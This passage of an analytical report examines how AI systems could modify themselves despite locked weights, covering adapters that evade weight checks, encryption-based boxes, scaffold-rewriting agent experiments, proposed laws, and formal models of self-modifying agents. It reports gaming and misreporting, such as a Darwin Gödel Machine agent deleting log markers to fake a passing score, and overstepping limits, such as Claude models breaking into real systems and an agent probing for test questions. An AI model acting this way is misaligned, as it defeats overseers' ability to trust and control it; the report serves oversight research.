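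Taalas built the chip for speed. Bajic, the company's co-founder, reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest rival he lists. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report, put the price of the completed purchase at up to $2.9 billion.

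Part of the chip remains rewritable. It also contains SRAM, an ordinary kind of fast memory, which holds the model's working record of the current text and any adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the behaviour of a model whose main weights stay fixed. Bajic presents support for one common type, the low-rank adapter, as a way to keep the model flexible. Where the original layer computes Wx from an input x, the layer with an adapter computes

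Wx + B(Ax)

Here W is the fixed matrix, and A and B are thin matrices trained separately. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, A might have 8 rows and B 8 columns. Together A and B would contain 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in W. The result is the same as replacing W with W + BA. Dherin and colleagues found that a passage of text is equivalent to a weight change of this form, with one row in A and one column in B instead of eight.

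A system that could load an adapter it had made could therefore change its effective weights without altering the etched ones. A checker that compared only the mask ROM with a trusted copy would not detect the change. To work as intended, the narrow definition has to count adapters as weights, and the owner has to disable adapters or protect them with signatures, like any other file.

The strongest physical lock may still be cheap. Paresh Kharya, a Taalas vice president, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having it made into chips in reasonable volumes, though this is a seller's estimate. The first product stores most weights at very low precision, which Bajic concedes makes its answers somewhat worse. The owner also cannot repair the weights. If the model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the owner can add an adapter, put a filter around the model or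 wait two months for new chips.

### The argument about rings

Locking part of a system doesn't necessarily keep its behaviour from changing. LessWrong readers once argued about this using operating systems as an example. Yudkowsky had doubted that one part of an AI's code could be made harder for the AI to modify than another. A commenter, who said they weren't a professional programmer, cited privilege rings as proof that engineers do this all the time. Designers in the 1970s pictured an operating system's privilege levels as concentric rings, with the kernel in ring 0 and ordinary programs in the outermost ring, now usually ring 3.

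In reply, the commenter was asked which ring would contain the part of the AI that chooses what to tell the user. The commenter protested that this covers nearly everything about the AI that nobody has built yet. That was the objection, because rings separate a small, trusted core from everything else, and nearly all of an AI's interesting behaviour lies outside that core. Another participant added that the rings would help only if they blocked bad self-modifications and let good ones through.

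Another comment showed how a locked part can become irrelevant. Suppose ring 0 contains the coding agent's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how correct the billing program is, and ring 3 contains the code that predicts the result of each action. Someone, or the agent itself, rewrites only the prediction code. The new code finds the action that best serves some other goal, such as finishing quickly, and predicts that this action will produce a perfect billing program and that every alternative will ruin it. The utility function ranks these predictions as before, so the agent takes the quick route and now pursues a different goal, even though ring 0 is unchanged.

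One person proposed testing the prediction code on cases with known answers and penalising the agent for errors, but thought this defence too weak because a well-made modification would leave those cases alone and falsify the rest. The original commenter then suggested putting only a small, reliable routine for blocking dangerous self-modifications in ring 0. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could tell that the routine was small without knowing what was in it.

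Someone else compared rings to a lid over a dangerous button, because a hand that slips now and then is unlikely to both open the lid and press the button. Another person replied that rings were a sensible addition to a system that is already safe, but shouldn't be the main reason to think it safe. The original commenter said rings were only ever meant as a good start.

A lid over a button prevents accidental presses because an accident then takes two independent slips, opening the lid and pressing the button. An agent whose goal is to press the button will open the lid on purpose. But a barrier has to tell good changes from bad only if it must let some through. The developer of a frozen model can forbid every change to its weights while it is in use, so no routine has to judge them. Someone still has to judge when the next version is ready to sign, and a signature only records that judgement.

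### Running the AI under encryption

In 2010, Christiano proposed a lock that lets the AI change itself in any way but keeps the result from reaching anyone until it passes a test. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with data without decrypting it.

A toy version works on single bits. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. The key holder encrypts a bit by adding a small even number and a multiple of 101 to it. One encryption of the bit 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 505 = 510. To decrypt, the key holder divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. Here the remainders are 7 and 5, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

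Someone without the key can calculate with these numbers. Their product is 364,140, which leaves a remainder of 35 and so decrypts to 1, the correct result for 1 × 1. Their sum is 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12 and so decrypts to 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1. Any program can be broken down into such additions and multiplications of bits.

But the remainders grow with each multiplication. Multiplying the product by 510 again would give a remainder of 35 × 5 = 175. Because 175 is larger than 101, division by 101 leaves 74, an even number, and the answer comes out as 0 when it should be 1. Practical schemes use different mathematics and far larger numbers, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the data needs a refresh, called a bootstrap, which takes a lot of computation.

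Christiano's plan was to encrypt the AI's program and run it without decrypting it. The AI would write the code of a candidate, perhaps an improved version of itself, to an encrypted output. The operators would then delete the AI. A test program, also running under encryption, would examine the candidate and produce one encrypted bit for pass or fail, and the operators would decrypt only that bit. They would run the candidate only if it passed, keeping it encrypted and decrypting only its final message.

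The argument for the lock is that if a computer could detect any effect of the AI's run from outside, it could tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The AI can't persuade the engineer either, because nobody can read what it writes.

The guarantee depends on a mathematical problem being as hard as cryptographers believe, and on the secret key not leaking, for instance through the radiation that computers emit. It also requires a test for whether an AI is safe, which Christiano conceded was probably very hard to devise. The proposal needs the good judge that the rings exchange asked for, and it gives that judge time to work. Encryption alone doesn't prevent changes to the weights. In the toy version, adding 510 to 714 turned an encrypted 1 into a 0 without using the key.

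Christiano acknowledged that the known schemes were very inefficient, and they remain so. The fastest recent figures are only for reading a prompt. In *TurboFHE* (2026), You, Yang and colleagues ran 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and in 25.3 seconds on eight. For generating text with the same model, *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token.

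A boxed AI would also have to choose each token under encryption and feed it back in, which Cachemir doesn't do. Kanpak and Unat built a system that runs this whole loop (*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, 2026). With GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, one H100 needed 77 minutes to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each further token. They did not run Llama-3-8B in full, but calculated that it would need at least 1,569 seconds per token. At that rate, a 2,000-token bug fix would take the coding agent 36 days.

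According to The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, specialised chips from Groq and Cerebras run the closely related Llama 3.1 8B without encryption at about 600 and 2,000 tokens per second for each user. Cachemir is roughly 60,000 to 190,000 times slower, and Kanpak and Unat's estimate is 0.9 million to 3.1 million times slower. Part of the gap is due to different hardware rather than encryption, because an unencrypted model would run slower on an H100 than on those chips.

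Kanpak and Unat leave the weights unencrypted because they want to hide a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model. Christiano's box has to encrypt the AI as well, so every multiplication of a weight by an input would involve two encrypted numbers. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that this takes substantially more computation than when only one number is encrypted.

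*FHE can't save us* estimates the general overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times and concludes that cryptographic boxes won't arrive in time to matter. That conclusion is plausible for now, but the essay's argument is weak where it uses a formula in which the overhead doubles with every further step in a chain of calculations. This would permanently rule out deep networks, but bootstrapping avoids the doubling. In Kanpak and Unat's formula, the number of bootstraps grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Their optimisations also cut the time per token for GPT-2 small from 4,715 seconds to 544.

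The essay also objects that whoever holds the keys decides whether and when a very powerful system gets out, which would be true even if encryption added no computation. Several parties could share the keys and the computation so that none could act alone, but the essay estimates that this would multiply the computation required by another 100 or more.

### Locks that nobody closed

Engineers sometimes need to switch off the locks on a server. Signature checking, for example, often has a mode that records a failed check but lets the program run anyway, so that engineers can test a new version of the inference program. An engineer may switch a server to this mode and forget to switch it back. If each of 1,000 servers has a one-in-1,000 chance of such a mistake, the chance that all of them are set up correctly is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

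Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which mistakes of this kind allowed its Claude models to break into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

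The tests were supposed to be isolated from the network but weren't, so the models had no isolation to defeat. These incidents involved network access rather than locked weights, but the locks on weights depend on similar settings, and network isolation often keeps an agent away from the servers that store the weights. The incidents are also a reason not to rely on a model to notice a missing barrier and hold back.

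Attestation catches some of these errors if the developer includes the server's settings in what the security chip measures, but it can't catch a wrong rule in a router elsewhere in the building. A more direct check is to run a small program every hour with the same permissions as the inference program. It tries to change a harmless marker stored beside the weights and to reach an outside address that the developer controls. If either attempt succeeds, an engineer gets an alarm. The program takes perhaps a day to write, though it tests only the routes that its author thought of.

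## Restricting tools, memory and work on successors

Even if a developer's security keeps a coding agent's weights unchanged for a year, the agent may behave quite differently by the end of it because somebody, perhaps the agent itself, has changed its scaffold. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much a system can gain from such changes while its weights stay frozen.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

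In the best-known of these experiments, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. A practical AI system cannot produce such proofs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

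It starts from a single agent, which consists of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. A fixed procedure analyses the logs of the parent's test runs and proposes a new feature.
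3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50 per cent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the share rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Picking the highest-scoring of many agents favours lucky results, so the researchers also tested the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, where they scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent.

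The full system outperformed two controls. In the first, the starting agent wrote every change, so later agents got better at coding but never used that skill on the scaffold. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The second control had no archive, and each working version replaced the one before it, so a bad change held back every later version.

The changes were ordinary engineering. One agent gained a tool that replaces a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. Others began attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt. The starting agent was deliberately basic, so much of the gain came from adding techniques engineers already knew. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but did worse than the best commercial agents.

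The improved scaffold also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent. An owner who responds to an agent's bad behaviour by replacing its weights may therefore leave most of the self-modification in place.

The agents worked in isolated sandboxes with time limits and little network access. They could change only their own Python code, which did not include the archive or the selection program. The archive recorded every change, and the researchers monitored this record and found no harmful behaviour. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

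In a separate run, an agent gamed its evaluation. The researchers wanted the machine to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the scaffold wrote markers into the log at every real tool call, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The hidden check then found no markers, although the model still had the fault.

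The agent could not see or edit the check, but it could edit the part of the scaffold that supplied the check with evidence. Hiding the check helped somewhat, because agents gamed the score more often when they could read the check.

### Scaffold-rewriting agents in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that suggests what to change next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, the new version's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the original's. The change made a clearer difference outside coding. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the original machine typically stayed at 0, a version the researchers adapted by hand reached 59 per cent, and the new version reached 71 per cent. The starting score of 0, however, only reflected answers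 in the wrong format.

These agents also gave themselves lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, and these improvements helped on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents never had control over the evaluation. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

The strongest comparable result of 2026 comes from Weco AI, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The company's own research agent spent eight days rewriting a simpler agent. Each candidate got the same dollar budget for a set of AI research tasks, and the system kept rewrites based on their scores on hidden data. It accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final rewritten agent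 also matched or beat Weco's on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting. Weco's agent is a much harder baseline than the basic starting agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with.

In the main run, though, one agent wrote the changes and a different agent received them. To test whether an improved agent is also a better improver, the researchers had one of the discovered agents do the rewriting. Three runs under that agent had an average final grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs under the company's agent. The researchers call this inconclusive, but it gives no sign of a cycle that speeds up.

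The Weco experiment also gives some evidence that self-rewriting agents do not have to learn reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. On 38 test cases from a kind of task not used in the run, the reward-hacking rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent for the final one. The company's own agent had a rate of 39 per cent, only about three cases more than the final agent. When a scoring script turned out to be broken, the rewritten agent repaired it instead of exploiting it.

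An agent can also rewrite the scaffold it runs on. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started four models on a 49-line scaffold. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 tasks, read the full records and edited the scaffold's code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average score on new tasks from 55.7 to 60.6 per cent, about level with the 59.6 per cent it reached in Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI's engineers maintain.

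The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna made itself worse, lowering its average score from 46.5 to 37.2 per cent. It had added a routine that deleted old messages when the record grew long, but this also removed information it needed, so it kept repeating its work. Luna treated the repetition as wasted effort and cut the record further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. In tasks that involved a customer, the deleted messages included the customer's requests.

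A simple fix can produce a large gain. The 49-line scaffold passed the full output of every command to the model, which often exceeded the model's input limit on one search benchmark. With Sol's scaffold, which shortened long outputs, the score on that benchmark rose from 34 to 90 per cent. Sol's scaffold made little difference on four other new benchmarks.

Other results are also mixed. An agent in *RSI-Env* (2026) changed only its scaffold and raised its score on a set of hard science questions from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent, but its score on short factual questions fell from 82.0 to 77.2 per cent. In *RSIGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rewrote a scaffold for a smaller model and raised its success rate on command-line tasks from 30 to 41 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the first rewrite. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic scaffold changes did not consistently beat using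 the same amount of computing for more attempts.

Frozen weights therefore seem to limit how capable a system can become, at least in the experiments so far, but they do little to keep its behaviour the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues similarly that freezing a model guarantees its capability will eventually stop rising, but not that its behaviour will stay steady until then. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it. If the argument is right, locked weights are worth having even when the scaffold can be edited, because they would block the second stage of a system such as *SIA* (2026), which changes the weights once scaffold changes stop helping.

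### Agents that find the setting themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers asked for the rewriting. Omohundro's argument is about systems that change themselves because doing so helps with some other goal. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, tested whether language-model agents would work out on their own that they needed to change themselves.

One task was a long series of arithmetic problems, but a configuration file limited the agent to too few messages to finish them. In another task, the agent responded too slowly to finish in time, and a setting in a file controlled its speed. The agent could edit both files from a command line, and easier versions of the tasks hinted at this option. In the hardest version, a careless edit would shut the agent down, and a nearby text file explained which edits were safe.

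An agent might fail because it doesn't see the need for a change or because it can't make one. To tell these apart, Fronsdal and Lindner also ran versions of the tests without the obstacle and versions with explicit instructions for the edit. Only the most capable models of the time showed much ability to work out the change themselves. They did worse with fewer hints, and no model passed the hardest tests. A carefully written system prompt improved results by 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the task.

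The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from late 2024, so their failures are no reassurance about current models. The tests also had no barrier to break, since the agent could edit the files and nobody had told it not to. An agent given the same task without permission to write to the file would have to ask for a higher limit.

A barrier did block an agent in a more recent case, an *RSIGym* experiment in which the agent was training a small model without access to the public internet. Early on, the agent tried to direct an evaluation job to an address in its own sandbox that would have recorded the incoming requests, presumably to see the test questions. The network rules blocked the attempt because they allowed only a short list of destinations. An engineer can write such rules in an afternoon, and they don't depend on guessing what the agent is trying to do. However,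 the agent made only one attempt, whereas Omohundro described a sustained search for a gap.

### Who may change what

To apply the middle definition, the software company has to decide who may change each thing that the scaffold will load or call in later sessions. It also needs a rule for training runs, because an agent could otherwise prepare a successor. One workable set of permissions for the coding agent looks like this:

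| Change | Who may make it | Cost to the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | An engineer, who may use the agent's wording | A few minutes per change |
| Notes that outlast the session | The agent, once an engineer has approved the entry | Reviewing time, and lessons that get lost |
| Scripts for the current session | The agent | None |
| Tools for later sessions | An engineer who has read the code | Some repeated work |
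| Scaffold code | An engineer, from an account the agent can't use | Automatic improvements |
| The agent's permissions | Somebody who isn't waiting for its work | Delays |
| Which model the scaffold calls | An engineer | Almost none |
| Training runs | A named person, within a computing budget | Occasional delays |

The notes are the most troublesome to review. If 30 agents each propose eight entries a day and an engineer spends one minute on each entry, the review takes four hours a day. People who do this every day will soon approve entries without reading them. The company could instead delete each agent's notes when its task is finished and let it propose one or two entries for permanent storage. Some useful facts would then be lost, such as how the billing tests take nine minutes, and agents would occasionally have to rediscover them.

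Scripts that an agent writes for the current session can stay unrestricted as long as the scaffold discards them afterwards. This matters because agents get a lot of use out of them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a software problem. It could still do so if the scaffold discarded its changes after each session, but it would start from the approved set of tools each time.

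The results above also allow a rough estimate of what a company loses by barring an agent from editing its own scaffold. In Xu's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well with the scaffold that engineers had built as with the one it had written itself. A company that uses a well-maintained commercial scaffold and forbids its agent to edit it therefore gives up little performance, but it does give up cheap labour. Weco's engineers spent two years on an agent that an automatic search then matched or beat in eight days. If such searches keep improving, companies will find it harder to justify paying people for the same work.

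As a compromise, the agent can propose scaffold changes and an engineer can decide whether to merge them, as software teams do with other code. Predicting what a change will do is harder than reading the code, at least for small scaffolds. Sol's had grown to 430 lines after five rounds. Luna's deletion routine would have looked like sensible housekeeping to most reviewers. In a later round, Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete. The system reran old tasks as a safeguard, but none of them belonged to that category. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which components of their final agent mattered and which were leftovers.

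Testing each version before merging it would catch some of these errors, but a good score doesn't show what the change will lead to. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later project in the same line as the Darwin Gödel Machine, found that an agent's score on coding tests can be a poor guide to how good its modified descendants will be. A reviewer who wants to limit self-improvement would have to look for changes that make later changes easier, which may not raise the score.

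Safeguards need to be outside anything the agent can edit. Xu put all the safeguards there, including the program that calls the model and records the run, the check on what an edit touches, the sandbox and the network limits, and recommends the same for agents in use. If the software company's agent can rewrite its scaffold, a rule such as "ask before deleting customer data" can't exist only in the scaffold. The database itself has to block unapproved deletions. Logs also need to be kept where the agent can't edit them, as the case of the missing markers shows.

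An engineer who is waiting for a bug fix has a strong reason to agree when the agent asks for wider permissions, such as one more password. One precaution is to have a colleague with less to gain decide instead, and to have the permission expire when the task ends. This causes delays mostly at night, when the agent may have to wait until morning for a decision.

The software company can restrict training runs by giving the agent an account without access to the processors that large runs need. An engineer can start the occasional small job, such as training the invoice model. If the agent did manage to train a new model, that model would do nothing until some program sent it work, which is why the table includes the choice of model. Locking that choice fails, however, if the agent can start the new model from its own command line and use it as a helper.

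An AI developer's agents run experiments all day, and if a person had to approve each one, many would wait overnight. Approving a computing budget for a batch of runs is more practical, but it doesn't prevent discoveries that need little computing. For example, an agent could find a better training method in small runs, and people could then use it in a large one.

How much the developer would lose depends on how good agents are at such work, and in published tests their gains have been modest. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. On a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result 1.0, the average was 0.166 and the best system reached 0.250. More than half of the submissions that changed anything did not change how the model learns. In *RSIGym*, the small model Qwen3.8-27B ran experiments to improve a copy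 of itself. Training on 472 examples raised a score from 0.58 to 0.75, but training on 856 left it at 0.58, and the project brought no overall gain. These figures probably understate what leading developers would lose under a ban. AI4AI-Bench gave agents four hours to write their code, and those developers have stronger models and far more time.

### Proposed limits on AI that develops AI

In September 2026, politicians and campaigners began to demand industry-wide limits. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that AI was rapidly improving itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quotes Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, as responding: "We need to stop, ban self-improving AI."

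Two cases help test the proposals that followed. In one, the software company's coding agent adds a rule to its own notes. In the other, an AI developer's agent writes the training code for its successor, and an engineer reads the code and starts the training run.

According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve" or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Employees who disable safeguards would face criminal penalties.

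Read literally, the phrase might cover both cases. A rule in the notes can make the agent better at its work, including writing further rules. The phrase would very likely also cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment with a frozen model that was already outdated. But Khanna seems to mean something narrower. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he explained the term on television as "AI that can train itself", without people doing the training, and said that nobody has the capability yet. By that definition, both cases are legal, because the notes don't train anything and an engineer is still involved in the other case, even if the agent wrote every line of the code.

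This also explains why Amodei described self-improvement as under way while Khanna placed it in the future. Amodei was presumably counting AI that speeds up human researchers' work. A ban that takes effect only when people are no longer involved at all would begin very late.

The part of the plan about objectives, containment and shutdown controls is easier to apply. An agent would break it by widening its own permissions or switching off a monitor without first asking an engineer. The permissions above make roughly the same distinction.

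At the end of September, the act existed as a plan and a summary. Common Dreams reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson hoped any safeguards would be voluntary and that President Trump expected the companies to police each other.

Khanna also supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and told NBC that it would specifically target recursive self-improvement. But the bill's central definition is based on what a system can do, not how it gained that ability. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill's summary defines a superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Companies that broke the ban could face dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

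Each test case is illegal under this definition only if the resulting system is capable enough. The words about easy modification may matter most, because changing the scaffold is about the easiest way to modify a system. Zhang and colleagues more than doubled a model's SWE-bench score that way. An inspector who tested a model only with its original scaffold could badly underestimate its capability, so inspectors would need to try the best scaffold that anyone, including the model, could build.

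The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency has set safety rules. During the pause, the developer could not train the successor if it counted as advanced, whoever wrote the code. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a further presentation on 23 September. The bill has not become law, and if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

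On 28 September, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, called on governments to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have made it safe. Its statement, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), repeated an appeal by the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk. The statement doesn't define recursive self-improvement or specify how strict the limit should be, so it doesn't settle either test case. A company could claim to comply by keeping one engineer in the process. The demand isn't binding, but a government that took it up could define the term.

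In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. He described the wait as an experiment.

This rule is easier to apply because it restricts one company's use of a model without defining self-improvement. It doesn't affect the software company's notes. If the developer in the second case were Anthropic and the agent ran on a brand-new model, the agent would have to wait two weeks before writing the training code, but an agent on an older model would not. Some work would still be hard to classify, such as speeding up a test program that both safety and capabilities researchers use.

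The two-week wait slows Anthropic's work only slightly. If the company released a new frontier model every four months, the wait would take up about 12 per cent of each model's time as the newest, and older models could do much of the work meanwhile. The limit is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time. It only delays the new model's work on a successor, and its value depends on whether two weeks of testing are enough to find a reason for a longer wait.

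## Building a system that does not want to modify itself

Engineers use locks and permissions to stop a system from changing itself. Everitt and colleagues assumed that all of these barriers had failed, so the agent in their model can make any change to itself at any time. They asked which agents would still leave themselves unmodified. They expected an agent that does not want to modify itself to be a more robust solution than one that is only prevented from doing so.

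### Three ways of valuing the future

Time in the model runs in steps. At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation. A policy is the complete rule for what the agent does after any possible history of actions and observations. Ordinary models keep the policy fixed, but here every action has two parts:

action at step t = (what the agent does in the world, the policy it will use at step t + 1)

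An agent that picks its current policy again has not modified itself. In a variant of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, and from then on does whatever is best according to that function.

This notion of self-modification is broad. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its policy, even if it was only trying to cross a crater. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a policy already specifies how the agent will respond to anything it might experience.

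The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so the total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

and can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Before it acts, the agent estimates this total for each of its options. How it treats itself depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on which policy it expects to be following by then.

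| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | Seeks it | Ends up caring only about its survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

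Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each. Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to switch to a utility function that gives every situation a score of 1. The discounted scores then add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. After the switch, the agent has no reason to do its job. In the worst case, it works only to survive and to keep anyone from switching it back.

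According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two actions do the same thing in the world but install different policies, the agent gives them the same value, because it assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions and so predicts the same future for both. It may then install a terrible policy for no reason. The proof requires that the agent's scores and predictions depend only on what happens in the world, not on the modifications themselves.

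By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen optimally up to some step and then considers a new policy that would do worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability, the new policy has a lower expected total utility than the old one, so an agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it.

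Theorem 16 still allows the agent to modify itself by switching to any equally good policy, such as a faster program that behaves the same way. The theorem also doesn't cover self-improvement, because it starts with a perfect agent that no change could improve. A realistic agent that plays chess badly has good reason to make itself play well. The result therefore supports Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but doesn't address his prediction that they will improve themselves.

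### A chess player with a faulty interface

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose agent that plays chess by typing its moves. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function returns that reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the utility function with the constant 1.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and honest play earns a reward of 0.6 a step. Its discounted total is then 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the agent types the command, it will stop trying to win, and its careless moves will earn 0.1 a step.

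| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent scores its future by the new function, which gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it types the command. The realistic agent foresees the careless moves and scores them by the old function, which gives 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before, so it is indifferent to typing the command, provided the command doesn't use up a move.

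The realistic agent might still cheat by altering the chess program to give a reward of 1 for every move, since its utility function copies the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent would be changing the input to its utility function, not the function itself. The agent that deleted the log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did something similar.

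In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent waters tomatoes and earns points for every plant that looks watered, but it can put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 based on how the tomatoes looked and 3.4 based on how many it had actually watered.

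Everitt and colleagues argue that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. But nobody writes down a formula for how a language model values the future, so researchers have to find out after training how the model treats its own future.

### How small errors grow

No agent chooses perfectly in a complicated environment. Tětek and colleagues examined what happens to Theorem 16 if the agent's first choice, which includes its choice of the next policy, may fall short of the best possible total by up to ε. They found that by step t, the expected loss can be as large as

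min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

This is a loss in the value the agent could still obtain from step t onwards. The proof uses discounting, which shrinks a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1)δ as seen from step 1. An agent that may err by ε can accept any later loss whose discounted size is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is there because the agent cannot lose more than all the value it could still obtain.

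With an error of ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the most the agent can lose is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at first, 0.10 at step 23 and 1.03 at step 45, and it reaches 10 at step 67. The agent may therefore adopt a policy that makes it worthless from step 67 on, because 66 rounds of discounting shrink a loss of 10 to just under 0.01. A more patient agent gets worse more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the same error takes about 918 steps before it can destroy all the value. An agent that couldn't modify itself and whose every choice was within ε of the best would never lose more than ε.

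An owner who discounted the future as steeply as the agent would not object, because the loss, discounted to the start, never exceeds 0.01. But designers often add a discount factor only to keep the calculations manageable, and the software company wants its billing program to work next year as well as next week.

Errors in the agent's knowledge don't grow like this. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10. If instead its predictions are wrong by up to one percentage point, the limit is about 1.65. Both limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, because the agent judges every modification by the same slightly wrong knowledge and never adopts a policy that is worse by that standard. If the agent also makes imperfect choices, it can again deteriorate exponentially.

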